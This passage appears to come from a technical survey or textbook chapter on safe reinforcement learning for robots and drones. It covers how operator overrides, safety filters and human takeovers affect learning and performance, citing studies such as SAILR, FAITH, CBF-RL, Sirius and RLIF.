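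A robot learner that ignores the operator's overrides also ignores damage to its own motors. An owner would usually want the policy to disregard the overrides but avoid wearing out a gearbox. Langlois and Everitt explain how the designer can get both. If the software records the action the robot carried out, Q-learning ignores any change to the policy's proposed action. If it records the proposed action instead, the change becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning adapts to it. This works only when the change depends only on the state and the proposed action.

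In the warehouse example, the learned value depends on how the software logs the robot's action. If it logs a rainy trip as "carry box" with a reward of 0, even Q-learning will learn that carrying boxes is worth 0.5. Q-learning keeps the value at 1 only if the software logs the action as "shut down" instead.

These results assume a finite number of states and unlimited visits to each. Langlois and Everitt add that random exploration doesn't guarantee those visits when something modifies the actions. Training a neural network on a robot for a few hours satisfies neither assumption, so for real robots the table above shows a tendency at best.

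### What to record after an override

Suppose a policy proposes a hard push, a filter replaces it with a gentle one, and the learning target is 0.792, as in the earlier cut-off example. The software has to assign that target to an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, lists four ways to do this, and the table adds a fifth, recording an ending.

| What the software records | Target for the hard push | Target for the gentle push |
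|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 0.792 | None |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 1 | −0.208 | None |
| The executed action | None | 0.792 |
| The executed action, plus the proposed one with a penalty of 1 | −0.208 | 0.792 |
| The proposed action, as an ending with reward −1 | −1 | None |

When a safety filter turns a robot arm's hard push into a gentle one, recording only the proposed action credits the hard push with what the gentle push achieved. That does no harm while the filter stays on, because proposing a hard push still produces a gentle one. If the owner later removes the filter, the arm will push hard.

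When a safety filter replaces the policy's action, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the action that was executed. Otherwise the critic attributes results to actions that never happened. But training on executed actions provides no evidence against the blocked action, so the policy may keep proposing it and rely on the filter.

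A filter can also turn many different proposals into the same action. If the policy proposes pushes of 30, 50 and 80 newtons, the filter may replace all three with the same gentle push. The data then don't show that 30 was closest to being acceptable. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next override. Its method increases the intervention gradually as the safety margin shrinks, so that the policy's proposals still have some effect on the action.

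Penalties supply the missing information directly, and some recent systems also record both the proposed and the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its critic on the executed action and separately penalizes the policy for unsafe proposals. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward, scaled to the size of the filter's correction. It stores the proposed action to train the policy and the executed action to train a model of how the robot moves.

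These papers give different advice because the records serve different purposes. A model of the robot's motion has to be trained on what the motors did. A penalty for a bad proposal has to be attached to the proposal, or the policy would learn to avoid the filter's safe replacement instead.

*FAITH* (2026) uses no penalty. It treats the filter as part of the system that the policy controls, so the policy's proposal counts as the action and the filtered result as its outcome. This allows the use of an on-policy algorithm despite the filter. The policy adapts to interventions only as far as they affect its task reward, so training does not discourage an unsafe proposal if the filter's replacement works just as well. That is acceptable in *FAITH* because the filter stays on after training.

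### Recording an override as an ending

An owner who plans to remove the filter after training needs a policy that is safe without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a system designed for this purpose. Before each action, SAILR estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the policy acts and if a fallback controller acts instead. It intervenes only when the policy's action is riskier than the fallback's by more than a set threshold.

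After an intervention, the fallback controller guides the robot to safety. The policy's training data instead contain the proposed action, a reward of −1 and a final state from which no further reward is possible. The policy learns nothing from the steps that the fallback controller chose, so an override loses as much training data as a stop would, even though the robot keeps moving.

SAILR assumes task rewards between 0 and 1, so continuing is always better than being stopped with a reward of −1. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step, as in the earlier example where the policy would learn to get itself stopped, the penalty for being stopped would need to be much larger.

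Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how much final performance this method can cost. Compared with the best policy, the finished policy loses at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, with early interventions weighted more heavily, and ε is how far training fell short of the best possible result on the altered data. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. If P is 1% and training goes perfectly, the loss is at most 2. If P is 50%, the limit on the loss is 100, the entire reward. So an intervention rule reduces reward only slightly if it rarely blocks good behaviour, but the proof gives no useful limit on the loss if it blocks good behaviour often.

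With an accurate risk estimate and a threshold of zero, the finished policy is also as safe as the fallback controller, again to within ε, even with the interventions switched off. This requires that SAILR would allow at least one action in every state. Otherwise the policy may collect reward on the way to a state where an override is unavoidable, despite the −1 penalty.

One experiment suggests that this condition matters in practice. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. One version of SAILR used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action. It had no violations in training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. The researchers think that the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. Versions that planned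 several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe. The absence of violations in training therefore doesn't show that the owner can safely remove the filter.

After training, all three versions performed about as well as a standard method that learns under a limit on expected violations, and they had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training. Each result comes from eight simulated runs, so none includes the wear, delays or sensor errors of a real robot.

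SAILR trains a policy to avoid overrides, because the policy's own actions cause them. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, rain causes the overrides, so the robot should learn to ignore them. If the software gave the robot −1 for every rainy trip, a trip outside would be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the robot would have even more reason to stay indoors. As with stops, the right way to record an override depends on its cause, so the log has to include the cause.

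### When a penalty speeds up learning

Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) found that a penalty for unsafe behaviour sped up learning on an insertion task, although such a penalty might be expected to slow learning by making the policy timid. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, they trained a stiff industrial arm, which pushes very hard when it meets an obstacle.

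Their safety system checks every command before it reaches the arm. If the arm can't reach the commanded position, or would have to move a joint too fast to get there, it stays where it is for that step and the attempt continues. If the contact force exceeds a limit, the attempt ends. These limits are tighter than the ones that trigger the arm's built-in emergency stop, which would halt the training session until a person restarted the robot. The researchers could therefore train the robot with little supervision.

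Before weighting, the reward includes a bonus of 200 for completing the task and a penalty of 10 for a safety violation. An experiment tested the penalty by training simulated arms with and without it. The task was to insert a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The experiment covered eight configurations, which differed in how many of the force controller's settings the policy could adjust. Each configuration was trained three times for 50,000 steps.

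The arms reached a reward of 100 by about 12,000 steps with the penalty, but needed as many as 20,000 without it. At 20 steps a second, the difference is about seven minutes of movement in a session that takes about 50 minutes including resets. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the penalty lowers the reward for the same behaviour whenever a violation occurs.

Collisions fell in every configuration, though by very different amounts. The configuration that learned fastest averaged 121 collisions per session with the penalty and 206 without it, a drop of 41%. Across all eight, the drop ranged from 1% to 53%. (The paper gives figures as high as 115% because it divides by the smaller number.)

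The penalty probably sped up learning because fewer attempts ended early, a problem that also held back the standard learner in the polishing study. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues report that some arms trained without the penalty got stuck repeating attempts that ended early in a collision.

Unlike the polishing study, this experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, because a collision ended the attempt in both conditions. But Cramer and colleagues' standard learner also received a penalty and still failed, so a penalty is not always enough. The size of the penalty probably matters too, and Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues tested only one size against no penalty. A much larger penalty could teach an arm not to touch the part at all, which would make insertion impossible.

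They also trained two of the configurations on a real arm, twice each for 20,000 steps, and both learned. The two configurations averaged 34 and 45 collisions per session on a ring with 0.2 millimetres of clearance, and 4 and 26 on a peg with only 0.05 millimetres of clearance, held in a slightly flexible part. All of these runs used the penalty, so the evidence that it speeds up learning comes only from simulation.

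### Policies with memory

An override can also affect a policy after training if the policy has a memory. A recurrent policy keeps a summary of what it has sensed, called the hidden state, and updates it at every step. This helps a drone that can't see all the surrounding traffic at once, since an aircraft that has left sensor range may still be nearby.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to recurrent policies and tests them on a simulated drone. While a pilot or a collision-avoidance system is flying, the drone does not carry out the policy's proposed actions, but the policy's hidden state keeps updating from observations that result from manoeuvres it did not choose. After the override, the researchers could recover less information about the task from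 the hidden state, and the risk of collision rose.

The effect can outlast the override. A disturbed memory leads to different actions, which take the drone along a different path, where its sensor readings disturb the memory further. Recording the executed action didn't prevent this, because the policy's inputs already included the turns the drone had actually made.

Conrad and colleagues tried three designs that give the policy information about the interruption, for example through a separate memory for it. Compared with a standard recurrent policy, the best design cut collisions after an override by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%. It performed no worse on flights without interruptions. They simulated only one drone flying at constant speed in a horizontal plane, so these percentages may not carry over to real aircraft. The added risk begins when the pilot hands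 back control, so the intervention rate doesn't capture it.

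## What automatic safety filters do to learning speed and final performance

A safety filter can override a policy many times a second throughout training without human supervision. Some filters slow learning and produce an overly cautious policy, while others shorten training and produce a policy that performs about as well as any safe policy could. The effect depends largely on how many safe actions the filter blocks and on whether the policy uses the same filter in training and deployment.

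### How a filter checks and changes an action

Some filters rely on a learned safety value. In *FAITH*, a harm function h(s) is negative while the robot is safe and positive during a violation, for example when an arm has entered the space around a person. The safety value of an action is the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes the action and then does everything it can to stay safe:

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)}

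An ordinary value is a sum of rewards, but the safety value is the highest h reached. Suppose h is −0.5 now and will rise to −0.2 and then to 0.1 even with the hardest braking. The action's safety value is 0.1, so the filter blocks it while the robot is still well clear of the person.

In practice a neural network estimates this value, and someone has to train that network. The filter in *CrossSafe* (2026) took two days to train on one graphics processor, works on several types of robot, and checks an action 25 times a second. Training a filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes three to five days. Its developers also watched recordings of the robot to make sure that the filter was enforcing the intended constraint, and not avoiding every object or preventing collisions by freezing the arm.

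A filter can also decide whether to allow an action by simulating what would happen next. Oh and colleagues built one for a simulated car. It simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps under a fallback controller. If the car nearly stops without hitting anything, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts instead. This method needs an accurate simulator and a resting state that is known to be safe, such as being parked for a car, and a humanoid in mid-stride has no such state.

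Filters based on optimisation search for the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the machine safe. At every step, a model predictive safety filter plans a short sequence of actions that respects all the limits and ends in a state from which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The filter picks a sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal, and carries out that action.

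A control barrier function takes much less computation. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) limits a robot's speed towards an obstacle to α times its distance from it. With α = 1 per second and the obstacle half a metre away, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 0.8 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.3 sideways, the filter uses one line of arithmetic to reduce the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.3 unchanged.

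That last filter projects the action, meaning it picks the nearest safe one, while the car's filter replaces the action with the fallback controller's, whatever the policy proposed. Projection keeps more of the proposal, but the nearest safe action isn't always useful. A robot heading straight for a pillar will slow to a stop in front of it when it should have gone round. The filter makes only the smallest correction, so the policy has to learn to propose the detour.

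### The largest safe set

Judging whether a filter blocks too much requires knowing how much it has to block. Oh and colleagues define the largest safe set, Ω*, as the largest set of failure-free states from which some choice of actions is certain to keep the machine within the set forever.

In a simulated test in *FAITH*, a block slides along a line and must stay between −1 and 1. It can speed up or slow down by at most 1 unit per second squared, so at speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. When it is moving right from position p, it is inside the largest safe set only if p + v²/2 ≤ 1. Moving right at speed 1, it can stop exactly at the edge from position 0.5, but from 0.6 it will overshoot whatever it does. The researchers drew 4,096 starting states, all with the block between −1 and 1, and in 350 of them the block could not avoid leaving that range.

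No policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the set. If one could, adding the states it passed through would enlarge the set, which is by definition already the largest possible. A smaller set can also be safe, but it rules out some actions unnecessarily.

Standard numerical methods can compute the largest safe set for a machine with up to about six state variables. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' tests had 40 or 72, depending on the task, so they had to approximate the set with a neural network.

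### Why a perfect filter need not cost performance

The ideal filter φ, introduced earlier, changes only the actions that would take the machine out of the largest safe set. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that training with this filter does not reduce final performance if the filter stays on afterwards. The best policy found with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. If a policy earns slightly less than the best filtered policy, it falls short of the best safe policy by at most the same amount.

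The proof compares two equations for the value of a state. Behind the filter, the policy may propose anything, but the machine carries out φ(s, a):

V(s) = maxₐ {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]}

Without a filter, a safe policy has to choose from the safe actions only:

V(s) = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}

Suppose a robot arm can push gently for a total reward of 0.8, back off for 0.3, or push hard, which is unsafe. A safety filter replaces the hard push with one of the other two actions. The highest total reward the arm can get with the filter is 0.8, whichever action the filter substitutes, and a safe policy without a filter has the same maximum.

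The same holds in every state, so the two equations are identical. Because γ is below 1, only one set of values satisfies them, so the best achievable reward is also the same. The policy and filter together take only safe actions and earn exactly the same reward in use as in training.

The result depends on several assumptions, and a real robot can break most of them.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
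|---|---|
| A perfect filter exists and doesn't change | Learned filters make errors, and some keep learning alongside the policy |
| Every training attempt starts in the largest safe set | A bad reset leaves the robot too close to an edge |
| The machine and the task stay the same | Gears wear and loads change |
| Rewards have upper and lower limits | Designers can usually ensure this |
| The learning algorithm would find the best policy on an ordinary problem | Neural networks trained for a few hours come with no such guarantee |
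| The filter stays on after training | The owner removes it to save computing |

A push can also put the robot outside the safe set, where there may be no safe action left and safety and performance can compete. In another simulated test in *FAITH*, a humanoid was shoved near a space reserved for people. When the robot couldn't both keep its balance and stay clear of that space, the filter let it fall over, away from the space. The robot stayed clear in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% under the most cautious filter in the comparison, but its average return (total reward per episode) was 80, compared with 115.5.

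The theorem also concerns only the limit of learning, no matter how long a policy takes to reach it. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work, so an owner with a week of robot time can't tell from the proof whether a filter will help.

Even when the theorem holds, safety limits can reduce reward. The sliding block earns the most reward at positions −2 and 2, which are outside its limits. The best safe controller scored about −219, while a policy behind a badly designed filter scored −187 but broke the limits in every episode. The limits themselves account for that difference of 32, and a perfect filter doesn't add to it.

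### The older view

Oh and colleagues cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), among other works, for the view that filters limit performance, but that paper's claim is narrower. It warns that a projected policy may not be the best if the learner ignored the projection during training. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers only policies trained with the filter in place.

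On a simulated driving task, a policy trained through the filter in *FAITH* reached a return of 19.2. When the researchers trained the policy without accounting for the filter's corrections, the return was 9.0, with wide variation between the three runs. Adding a filter to a finished policy can therefore halve its performance, though the same kind of filter may reduce performance very little if the policy trains with it from the start.

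### What a cautious filter costs

Most real filters block more than safety requires. Suppose a mobile robot can safely reach its goal in 10 steps by passing close to a workbench, but the filter forces a wider detour that takes 16. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the short route is worth 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and the long one 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44. The robot loses over a quarter of its discounted reward, and further training cannot recover this loss unless the owner loosens the filter.

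The size of that loss depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the loss would be only 6%, but the trip would still take 60% longer and delay the customer.

*FAITH* shows the same effect in a simulated humanoid that had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping out of protected areas, over 4,096 episodes. The speed-limit filters in the table work like the one in *CBF-RL*. With a gain α of 0, they do not let the robot move any closer to a protected area.

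| Filter | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Speed limit, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Speed limit, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Speed limit, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The strictest speed limit reduced return by 14% compared with the unfiltered policy. Raising α to 0.1 recovered some of that loss without reducing safety, so the strictest limit was more cautious than it needed to be. The filter in *FAITH* was as safe and reduced return by less than 3%. But the *FAITH* policy was trained with its filter, while the speed limits were added to a policy trained without one, so the difference in results reflects both the filter and the training.

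### Testing the theorem on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task a car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated ahead and the other used a learned safety value. They compared the filters with a standard off-policy learner whose episodes ended at the first violation, and with a method that allows expected violations up to a limit. Each method ran five times on each task, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

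The filter that simulated ahead allowed no violations in any run. The filter that used a learned safety value allowed some because its network made errors, but there were fewer than with either unfiltered method. By the end of training, policies trained with filters performed as well as or better than those trained without them. This is consistent with the theorem holding approximately for approximate filters.

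On the circle task, the car also learned substantially faster with the filter that simulated ahead. Driving faster along the circle makes it easier to hit the wall, and Oh and colleagues think the filter kept the data focused on useful driving. The advantage was smaller on the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the pillars.

The standard learner was at a disadvantage here because every violation ended its episode early. The limits in the robotic polishing study stalled learning in the same way. A filter that keeps the episode going looks better against such a learner than it would against one that could continue after a crash, which is possible only in simulation.

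The comparison also leaves out the work of building the filters. Both relied on a safety policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as were allowed for the goal task. Oh and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds for the learned safety value and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. An owner can spread this work over many tasks by reusing the filter, as long as the machine and the definition of failure stay the same. For a single task, building the filter could easily take more simulation than it saves.

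### Training a drone behind its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of training a drone with the same safety filter it will later fly with. They simulated a small quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, at 50 steps a second. Each step earned up to 1 point for staying close to the path, so a perfect flight would score 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so tracking the path perfectly would have been unsafe, and the policy had to adapt to the filter.

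The filter was a model predictive one that planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. The researchers made three changes to ordinary training:

- The filter corrected unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards.
- The reward fell by α times the squared size of each correction, where α sets the strength of the penalty.
- Each attempt began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. If a randomly drawn state failed this test, the software drew another.

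The researchers trained five policies for each combination of changes and tested every policy with the filter on, from 100 starting points. With all three changes and α = 1, the average return was 214.1. Policies trained without the filter averaged 200.2. They also flew much less smoothly, because a policy trained this way keeps steering toward the limit and the filter keeps correcting it, which is called chattering. The measure of how sharply the motor commands changed was 16.4 for these policies and 7.5 for those trained with the filter.

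Training with a filter increased return modestly. Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits reached a return of 210.3, with individual flights varying by around 14 points either way. Most of the improvement over the plain baseline therefore didn't require a filter during training.

The drone broke its limits in 82.8% of training steps without the three changes and in 0.22% with all three. Even the best penalty only reduced the rate to 67.0%. The violations that remained with all three changes occurred because the researchers let the filter relax the limits slightly when it couldn't find a plan that stayed within them.

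The 82.8% figure comes from a setup in which unfiltered attempts continued after a violation, so a drone that strayed outside early could add a violation at every step for the rest of the flight. The researchers let attempts continue because ending them early had prevented the unfiltered policies from learning at all. With a real drone and real walls, the first violation might well have ended the flight.

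Tests of the changes, separately and in combination, suggest that filtering the actions removed nearly all the violations. They also suggest that penalising corrections made the flying smoother and raised the return, and that safe starting states sped up learning considerably.

### Fewer interactions, more computing

Versions with both filtering and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer interactions than ordinary training to pass a return of 200. But the filter had to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A training step took 11.6 milliseconds with all three changes and 2.3 without them, about five times as long.

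Whether the filter shortens training depends on how long an interaction takes without it. If an interaction takes time c without the filter and the filter adds time f, then with 2.5 times fewer interactions, training is faster overall when c + f < 2.5c, or f < 1.5c. In this simulator, c was 2.3 milliseconds and f was 9.3 milliseconds, so the filter made training slower.

A physical drone that acts 50 times a second takes 20 milliseconds per interaction however fast its computer is. If the filter finishes its calculation within that time, f is zero. The table assumes, for illustration, that filtered training needs a million interactions and that the computer handles each one in time.

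| | Unfiltered (2.5 million interactions) | Filtered (1 million interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator | 1.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Physical drone | 13.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The hours on the physical drone exclude battery changes, resets and repairs, and the unfiltered drone would probably need far more repairs. So the owner pays for extra computing but saves flying time, which usually costs much more.

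Nobody has yet confirmed this saving on the real machine. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained all their policies in simulation and used real drones only to test the finished ones. They flew each version five times around a flat figure of eight. Policies trained with the filter (α = 1) averaged 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 311.7 for policies trained with a penalty for violations and 263.5 for policies trained with neither. As in simulation, the filter gave a large gain over plain training and a small one over the penalty.

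For these flights they trained in a more detailed simulator that included the drone's own software. Each step took 14.4 milliseconds without the filter and 16.4 with it, so f was only 2 milliseconds. If filtering saved as many interactions on this task, it would have saved time even in simulation.

Filters that need less computation shift the balance further. The filter in *FAITH* is a network that outputs the corrected action directly. Replacing the network with a search through 1,025 random actions made filtering 18 times slower and no better.

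### Why corrections need a penalty

A perfect filter preserves the best policy without a penalty, but the policy may need one to learn in reasonable time. The difficulty is that the filter can turn different actions into the same one, as in the earlier example where pushes of 30, 50 and 80 newtons all became the same gentle push. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and show how it affects learning.

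Many algorithms improve a policy by finding which small change in the action would raise its estimated value. If a safety filter gives every push above the limit the same result, the estimate is flat there. Reducing the push from 50 newtons to 49 changes nothing, so the algorithm gets no signal to move towards the safe region. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, researchers adjusted a policy's action over 50 updates to raise its estimated value. Without a filter, it reached the best action, which was safe. With a filter, it settled on an unsafe action, and the filter's correction of that action wasn't the best safe action either.

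Engineers can instead build the filter into the policy as its last layer, so that the algorithm can calculate how the filter responds to each change. The problem remains, because the filter's output is still the same for 50 and 49. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this design than when the filter was treated as part of the environment, where errors in the estimated value can leave a slight slope for the algorithm to follow. With suitable remedies, the built-in filter performed as well as the other design and sometimes better. They also proved that the best achievable reward is the same for both designs, so aliasing makes the best policy harder to find but doesn't lower its reward.

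The usual remedy is the penalty from the drone study, which grows with the square of the correction. Suppose the filter limits pushes to 20 newtons and the penalty is 0.001 per squared newton. The penalty is then 3.6 for an 80-newton push, 0.9 for a 50-newton push and 0.1 for a 30-newton push. Because a 49-newton push is now penalized slightly less than a 50-newton push, the policy can gradually learn to reduce its pushes to 20 newtons.

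A fixed penalty for every intervention doesn't increase with the size of the correction, and it is hard to set. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried several values on a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 left the number of interventions unchanged. At 0.1, the policy put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, and its performance collapsed.

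The drone's return was less sensitive to the size of the penalty. With the filter on, it stayed between 210.7 and 214.1 from α = 0.1 to α = 10, and fell to 202.4 only at α = 100. In theory, even a large penalty shouldn't lower the return, because the best policy can propose the safe action itself and never be penalized. But a policy that explores at random near a limit will sometimes cross it, so under a very large penalty it probably learns to stay farther away.

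### Removing the filter

The separation theorem requires the filter to stay on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested their policies without it:

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Behind the filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Behind the filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Behind the filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
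| Ordinary training | 200.2 | 222.1 |

The policy with the highest return was almost useless without the safety filter, because it had learned to fly the drone with the filter supplying part of the control. With a penalty ten times stronger, the average return was 3.4 points lower with the filter on, but it held up when the filter was removed. However, the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went badly wrong. At α = 100, the results were steadier but the return was lower.

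A high return doesn't mean the flight was safe. Every version broke the limits once the filter was off, though versions with stronger penalties did so less often. Ordinary training did best without the filter partly because the drone could then follow the path beyond the permitted space.

Yang and colleagues found the same dependence in a simpler setting, a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They tested each policy in over 1,000 random layouts.

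| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy that had trained behind it with no penalty did worse than a policy that had trained without one. The unfiltered policy had lost reward for hitting things during training, while the filtered policy had never experienced a collision and nothing in its reward discouraged it from heading for one.

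When policies were tested without the filter, those trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded less than one percentage point more often than those trained with the penalty alone. Most of what the policy learned about avoiding obstacles therefore seems to have come from the penalty. The filter still prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It helped somewhat more when training included random disturbances to the movement, raising success from 87.6% with the penalty alone to 91.7%.

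Owners have reason to remove the filter, because a walking robot has limited computing power and a filter that relies on noisy sensors can misjudge where obstacles are. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid in simulation with both a filter and a penalty, then ran the policy on a real robot without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when the commanded direction led into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the filter or the penalty could not do. These were demonstrations without a failure rate, so an owner could not use them to show an insurer how often the robot fails.

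A policy's dependence on its safety filter is harmless as long as the filter stays on and works. The owner should treat a filter failure as a failure of the whole controller, because the policy may be unable to complete even a simple flight without the filter.

### Acting before the emergency brake

Some filters intervene only at the last moment, so the correction has to be abrupt. Thumm and colleagues used such a filter on a robot arm that shares its space with a person. At every control step, the filter plans one more step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop, and checks that plan against every place the person could reach in that time. If they might collide, the arm carries out the stop verified one step earlier. A verified stop is always available, but it can mean sudden braking, which is uncomfortable for people nearby and strains the machine. The arm also loses time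 recovering from a full stop.

Each policy action lasts several control steps. The researchers added a second check before each action begins, to test whether the arm could complete the whole action and then stop safely. If it couldn't, one version of the system tried random actions until one passed, and kept the arm still if none did. The other version projected the action by shortening the movement to the clear part of the path. The original filter remained as a backup.

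In simulation, the arm with only the original filter braked in up to 7.5% of steps early in training and 2.5% by the end. Either form of early check cut the final rate to about 0.25%, or from ten emergency stops to one in a full 400-step episode. Random replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly.

On simulated navigation tasks, projection again removed most of the braking with a slight loss of reward. Random replacement worked less well because it often failed to find a safe action. Thumm and colleagues also tried a method that learns to keep interventions below a set number, without any early check. On the arm task, even after extensive tuning, it couldn't learn a policy that both performed well and braked less.

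The 0.25% figure counts only emergency stops, although early corrections are also overrides. The early check is also more cautious than the original filter because it has to allow for everything the person might do during the whole action. It sometimes rejects a movement that would have been safe, since the person would have stepped away. The filter therefore gains some smoothness by permitting fewer movements, which may explain the small loss of performance under projection. The researchers also ran the trained policies on a real arm and saw smoother movements and fewer stops, but they published only a video of those runs, without counts.

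## Human takeovers as training data

A person who takes over from a robot can show it how to do its job, while a safety filter can only replace dangerous actions. Suppose an arm is plugging in a USB cable and acts ten times a second. It approaches the slot well for 40 interactions, then pushes the connector against the edge for 15. The operator takes over for 20 interactions to lift the connector and line it up, and the policy then pushes it in over another 10.

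One could conclude from this takeover that the policy was failing, that the operator's actions were better, and that the 15 interactions before the takeover were bad. Any of these conclusions could be wrong, because the operator may have been impatient, steered clumsily, or reacted long after the real mistake. Learning methods differ in which ones they rely on.

### Copying the person's actions

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce a person's actions, without any reward. The simplest kind, behavioural cloning, copies recorded demonstrations. A small error takes the robot into a state the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes a larger one. The loss of performance can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss.

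DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the policy drive and then asks an expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached. The loss then grows only in proportion to the task's length. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that naming the right action without being in control is unnatural for fast-moving robots and cars. HG-DAgger, a later variant of DAgger, lets the expert take over instead and adds the expert's actions to the training data. In the USB example, HG-DAgger copies the operator's 20 interactions and ignores the other 65. If those 20 were clumsy, the policy learns to be clumsy, because it has no reward to correct it.

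*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) made the copying more selective with a system called Sirius. Sirius sorts the data into four classes and weights each class c by P*(c)/P(c), where P(c) is the class's share of the recorded data and P*(c) is its intended share in training. The recorded shares in this table are invented, but the rest follows Sirius's rules.

| Class | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
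|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 interactions before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other actions by the policy | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Sirius drops the last fifteen interactions before each human takeover, which together last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. This keeps the policy from copying its own mistakes but doesn't teach it to avoid them.

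In two simulated tasks, success peaked when takeovers made up half of the training weight. Liu and colleagues think that a smaller share wastes the corrections and a larger one leaves the data too uniform. They also tried keeping only 500 recorded attempts, out of more than 3,000 on one task and 1,600 on the other. Keeping those with the most takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, and the policy reached 90% success in half the training time, which suggests that attempts that needed help were more useful as training data than attempts that went smoothly.

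### Learning from when the person steps in

Seeing that a robot is doing badly is often easier than doing better. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid that situation, as it should.

RLIF uses the timing of takeovers as its only reward. The last action before a takeover gets −1 and everything else gets 0. Ordinary value learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 14 interactions earlier that reliably leads to the takeover has a value of about −0.87. RLIF thus marks the bad stretch before a takeover without a fixed two-second window. It keeps the person's actions as data, unlike SAILR, which also uses a −1 but ends the record at the takeover.

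The researchers tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. The table shows scores for a two-legged walker and for a robot hand turning a pen, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. Each HG-DAgger score is the better result from two versions that differed in when the expert stepped in.

| Task and skill of the expert | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
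|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walking, about 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 74 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

Imitation did slightly better than RLIF when it had an excellent walker to copy. When the walker was poor, imitation also performed poorly, while RLIF still learned to walk well. But RLIF lost most of its advantage when takeovers were random, so its success depended on the expert stepping in at the right moments.

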